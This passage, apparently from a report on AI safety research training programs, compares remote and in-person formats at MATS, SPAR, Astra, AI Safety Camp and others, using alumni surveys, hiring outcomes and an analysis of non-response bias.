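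Two hiring processes among 26 people are not many, but five weeks is a short time, and some employers work in the same building. One is Apollo Research, a technical AI safety research organization that LASR Labs says has hired its alumni.

Mentors offer a more direct route to a job. At Astra, a host organization sees months of a fellow's work before deciding whether to make an offer, and Constellation expects many fellows to join one of the participating organizations. During Astra, Michael Chen worked with METR, which evaluates AI models, and he joined its policy team immediately afterwards. This route probably depends least on the office, because a mentor who has met a fellow on video every week for three months can also judge their work and write a reference. SPAR reports that some of its mentees have built lasting collaborations with their mentors.

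Contact with people whom a fellow would have had no reason to call is harder to replace remotely. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, credits MATS with making the organization possible. Hobbhahn writes on MATS's website that founders "need to know and trust each other," and the program let them get to know one another and watch each other's research progress before committing to anything. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began working with Daniel Kokotajlo through Astra, and the scenario they started there became *AI 2027*. People also start organizations with colleagues they met online, but they have to decide earlier whom to call.

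### What MATS alumni valued

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people, 46% of those alumni, answered. Of the respondents, 82% called their peers the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Sixty-three percent had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser.

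The high rating for peers is the survey's best evidence for having scholars work in an office, since an online program can supply a mentor more easily than dozens of colleagues at nearby desks. One respondent said they had made connections and refined ideas in ways that would have been impossible outside Berkeley. Another had joined the LISA office because of MATS and met many more people there. However, online cohorts also have peers, and MATS didn't report remote scholars' answers separately.

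Working in the office didn't help everyone. Fifteen percent of respondents had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about, and 46% said they would still benefit from more research collaborators. One respondent said the experience had been slightly negative and had left them feeling they had no place in the AI safety community.

Contacts were only part of how MATS helped people find work. Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job since the program and got past the first round of interviews. When asked how MATS had helped with these applications, 49% cited better research or technical skills and 38% cited credentials that employers could recognize. Of the 123 people who responded to a 2025 alumni survey by MATS, 32 credited their skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A remote program can provide most of these benefits,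 though participants who work ten hours a week will have less to put on a résumé.

### Arranging contacts online

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center at Oxford that has since closed, ran a summer fellowship online in 2020 because of the pandemic. The fellowship had met in person before FHI took it over. Twenty-seven fellows worked for six weeks on subjects including AI governance, biosecurity and technical AI safety. Most had a mentor, whom they met about once a week.

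One organizer set up about 80 one-to-one introductions, mainly between fellows and FHI researchers. Fellows later rated each part of the program on a scale from −1 (harmful) to 2 (very valuable). The introductions scored 1.67, just behind mentoring at 1.73. Weekly calls between pairs of fellows scored 1.44, and social events 1.32.

The default online office scored 0.06. The organizers tried it for a day in the first week and then kept it for the rest of the program, but it got in the way of fellows who were trying to build something livelier themselves. The organizers concluded that a low-effort online office may be worse than none. Their Slack workspace was useful for coordination but led to little discussion of research. Online contact worked best when someone had decided in advance who should talk to whom.

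Arranging introductions takes a lot of work. The fellows got about three each, which took perhaps 100 hours of researchers' time in addition to the organizer's. At the same rate, SPAR's 309 mentees in fall 2025 would have needed more than 900 introductions and over 1,100 hours of researchers' time. In an office, some of these meetings happen without anyone scheduling them.

Fellows rated the program 8.6 out of 10 compared with what they would otherwise have done. The organizers had thought it might be awkward and unproductive, but they found the culture surprisingly good for a remote program. In two cases, a fellow and mentor went on to do paid work together. The organizers still thought meeting in person would have been better in many ways, particularly for culture and networking.

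Fifteen fellows reported difficulty with their mental health, and the organizers considered three of these cases significant. Four of the 15 said the fellowship had contributed. Two blamed open-ended work with no clear path to success, one blamed feeling like an impostor, and one blamed time zones. Only the time zone problem is specific to remote work. Thirteen fellows said the program had supported them, mostly through one-to-one conversations. The program ran in the first summer of the pandemic and had no in-person comparison group, so the figures can't show whether working remotely made anyone's mental health worse.

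Some scholars told MATS that they felt more isolated in its 2024 extension than in the main program, and their suggestions included regular group discussions for those working remotely. Alumni advised future remote scholars to choose their location carefully and at least visit London or Berkeley.

SPAR tries to introduce participants to many employers at once. Its online Demo Day in May 2025 ran for four and a half hours, with posters and short talks on more than 40 projects. According to SPAR (2025), the career fair included METR, MATS and Constellation. An event like this lets someone in Delhi or Buenos Aires meet employers without flying to see them. But it lasts only an afternoon, whereas a fellow at LISA may eat with potential employers for three months.

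Working in an office also lets colleagues mention promising people to someone who is hiring. Kairos, which runs SPAR, is piloting a substitute for this. Its funding announcement (Kairos, 2026) describes Talent Commons, a database through which programs can share information about participants who agree to it. Kairos also says that short in-person workshops seem to be the best way it knows to get people who have already encountered AI safety to move into it full-time. It gives no figures, and it has an interest in the claim because it is expanding its own workshops. But it also runs the largest remote program, so its view carries some weight.

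### What the career figures count

The programs' headline figures for alumni careers range from about 8% to 90%, but they count different people and different kinds of work.

| Program | Published result | Who was counted | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 survey | 78% | 72 respondents, 46% of alumni | AI safety jobs, internships and independent research |
| MATS, 2026 | About 80% | Alumni; number of replies not given | Work in AI safety or security |
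| MATS extension, 2024 | 61% | 18 of 36 scholars, five months later | Full-time AI safety work |
| LASR Labs, 2026 | 90% | Alumni of previous cohorts; number not given | Work in AI safety or security |
| Astra | Over 80% | First cohort; number not given | Full-time AI safety roles |
| Kairos, 2026 | About 80 people | More than 1,000 trained across all its programs | Full-time roles at core AI safety organizations |
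| AI Safety Camp | 71% | 24 respondents from all camps | AI safety work, including side projects |

MATS has applied its 80% figure to different groups. One call for applications limited it to alumni who had graduated before 2025, while the Summer 2026 announcement and MATS's home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, apply it to alumni in general. The difference matters because recent graduates have had less time to find work. About three-quarters of fellows continue into the funded extension. If MATS counts them, some of its alumni "working in the field" are still in the program.

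The extension survey's results were less encouraging. Of the 18 scholars who replied, 11 were working full-time on AI safety five months later, four were doing some related work, and three had no job. A third of the 18 were doing independent research, for which it can be hard to maintain funding. Most scholars had aimed to join a leading AI lab, but MATS identified no clear case of one who succeeded. As with publications, MATS didn't split these results by location.

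CLR does not publish the share of its fellows who are hired. According to CLR's *Summer Research Fellowship*, most of the researchers CLR hired over the last four years had been summer fellows. But a small organization could hire mostly former fellows and still not hire most of its fellows. In 2025, CLR took four fellows and hired one of them, Daniel Tan, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*.

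The low figure for Kairos is even less comparable with the others. Kairos had an AI agent search for people from its past programs who now work full-time in AI safety, and staff then checked each one by hand. Kairos' job advertisement *Head of SPAR* puts the total trained at more than 1,000, which makes the share under 8%. But that total includes student group organizers and workshop participants as well as SPAR mentees. Kairos also counts only people at organizations that meet its own fairly high bar. MATS's 78% would have been 49% without the respondents doing independent research.

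Several programs can also count the same person. Naci Cankaya, whom MATS features on its home page, had mentors at both SPAR and MATS. MATS lists Apollo among its alumni's start-ups, and AI Safety Camp's organizers list two Apollo founders and four other Apollo jobs among their own alumni's successes. Both programs may have helped, but adding their claims together would overstate how many researchers they produced.

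Someone who keeps a software engineering job while doing AI Safety Camp part-time has to quit that job afterwards to work on AI safety full-time. A MATS fellow may have already left their job and has to find new work, whether or not it is in AI safety. Alumni of full-time programs could therefore be more likely to end up in the field, but also more likely to be out of work.

### AI Safety Camp's new researchers

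Arb Research tried to estimate how many people became researchers because of AI Safety Camp. It took the 21 of 101 online participants who first published on AI safety after the camp and removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have entered AI safety anyway. That left eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction after the camp. One was Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization in Berkeley.

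Arb also surveyed participants from every camp, including the in-person ones. Four of the 24 respondents called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Arb gave most weight to the 7.9% figure and estimated, with only 70% confidence, that the camp would turn 5% to 10% of participants into new researchers. Because the 7.9% comes from eight cases out of 101, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

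Arb estimated the cost per new researcher by dividing the camp's proposed annual budget by the number of new researchers it expected from 100 participants. Its lowest estimate, $6,000, assumed a budget of $60,000 and that 10% of participants would become researchers. Its highest, $60,000, assumed a budget of $300,000 and a rate of 5%. The two middle estimates were $12,000 and $30,000. For comparison, Arb calculated that Long-Term Future Fund grants to people building their skills in AI safety cost about $53,000 a year each.

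The lower estimates look cheap partly because participants are mostly unpaid. If one in 10 to 20 participants becomes a researcher, and each participant puts in 140 hours, each new researcher takes 1,400 to 2,800 hours of mostly unpaid work. Some of that work produces useful research, so not all of it should be counted as training. Arb also assumes that the rate from earlier, smaller camps holds in a much larger one. The fourth camp had 32 participants besides its project leads, and the ninth had 130.

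Arb disclosed a conflict of interest in the assessment. The camp's organizers had commissioned it, and Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were camp alumni with friends in the community. Sam Holton, the lead author, investigated independently, but the directors and the organizers could comment on the draft before publication. Arb also presented Leech as a representative example of the researchers the camp produces. The calculations are easy to check, but deciding who had "plausibly" changed direction required judgment. Moving a few people into or out of the group of eight would change the cost considerably.

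Leech thought the most important thing the camp provided was encouragement, a sort of permission to attempt the research. Leech guessed that this encouragement works 20 times better in person, and that perhaps a quarter of their own cohort had needed it. The 20-times figure is only the intuition of someone who attended the 2018 in-person camp. But if it is even roughly right, an online camp is much less valuable for hesitant newcomers, who are among the people most likely to need a program. Arb's eight cases show that people can change direction after an online camp, but not how many more would have done so in person.

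The median respondent to Arb's survey had interacted with five people from the camp after it ended. According to MATS, the median scholar in its winter 2023–24 program reported making five professional connections. The two figures are hard to compare because MATS asked about new connections at the end of the program, while Arb asked about later interactions and included people from in-person camps.

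### The people who didn't answer

In surveys of alumni, 78% of MATS respondents and 71% of AI Safety Camp respondents were in the field. But 54% of MATS alumni and about 90% of camp participants didn't answer, and people who had left the field had less reason to respond.

The share of alumni in the field would be lowest if none of the non-respondents were in it. For MATS, 78% of 72 respondents is 56 people, or 36% of roughly 157 alumni. For the camp, the lowest share is 7%, or 17 of 249 people. If every non-respondent was in the field, the shares would be 90% for MATS and 97% for the camp.

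| | MATS | AI Safety Camp |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents in the field | 56 of 72 (78%) | 17 of 24 (71%) |
| If no non-respondent was | 36% | 7% |
| If every non-respondent was | 90% | 97% |

Both extremes are very unlikely, but the camp's range is so wide that its true share could be well below MATS's or somewhat above it. The fivefold gap between 36% and 7% comes almost entirely from the response rates, since MATS got replies from nearly five times as large a share of its alumni as Arb did from the camp's.

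Even if everyone had responded, the comparison wouldn't have isolated the effect of format. MATS had some remote scholars, and Arb's survey included people from in-person camps. Arb also counted side projects, which a participant could pursue while keeping an unrelated job. MATS selected far more strictly and paid people to work full-time, so its alumni would probably have done better even if everyone had worked online. Many people in both groups were already moving into the field, including eight of the 24 camp respondents, who had begun before the camp started.
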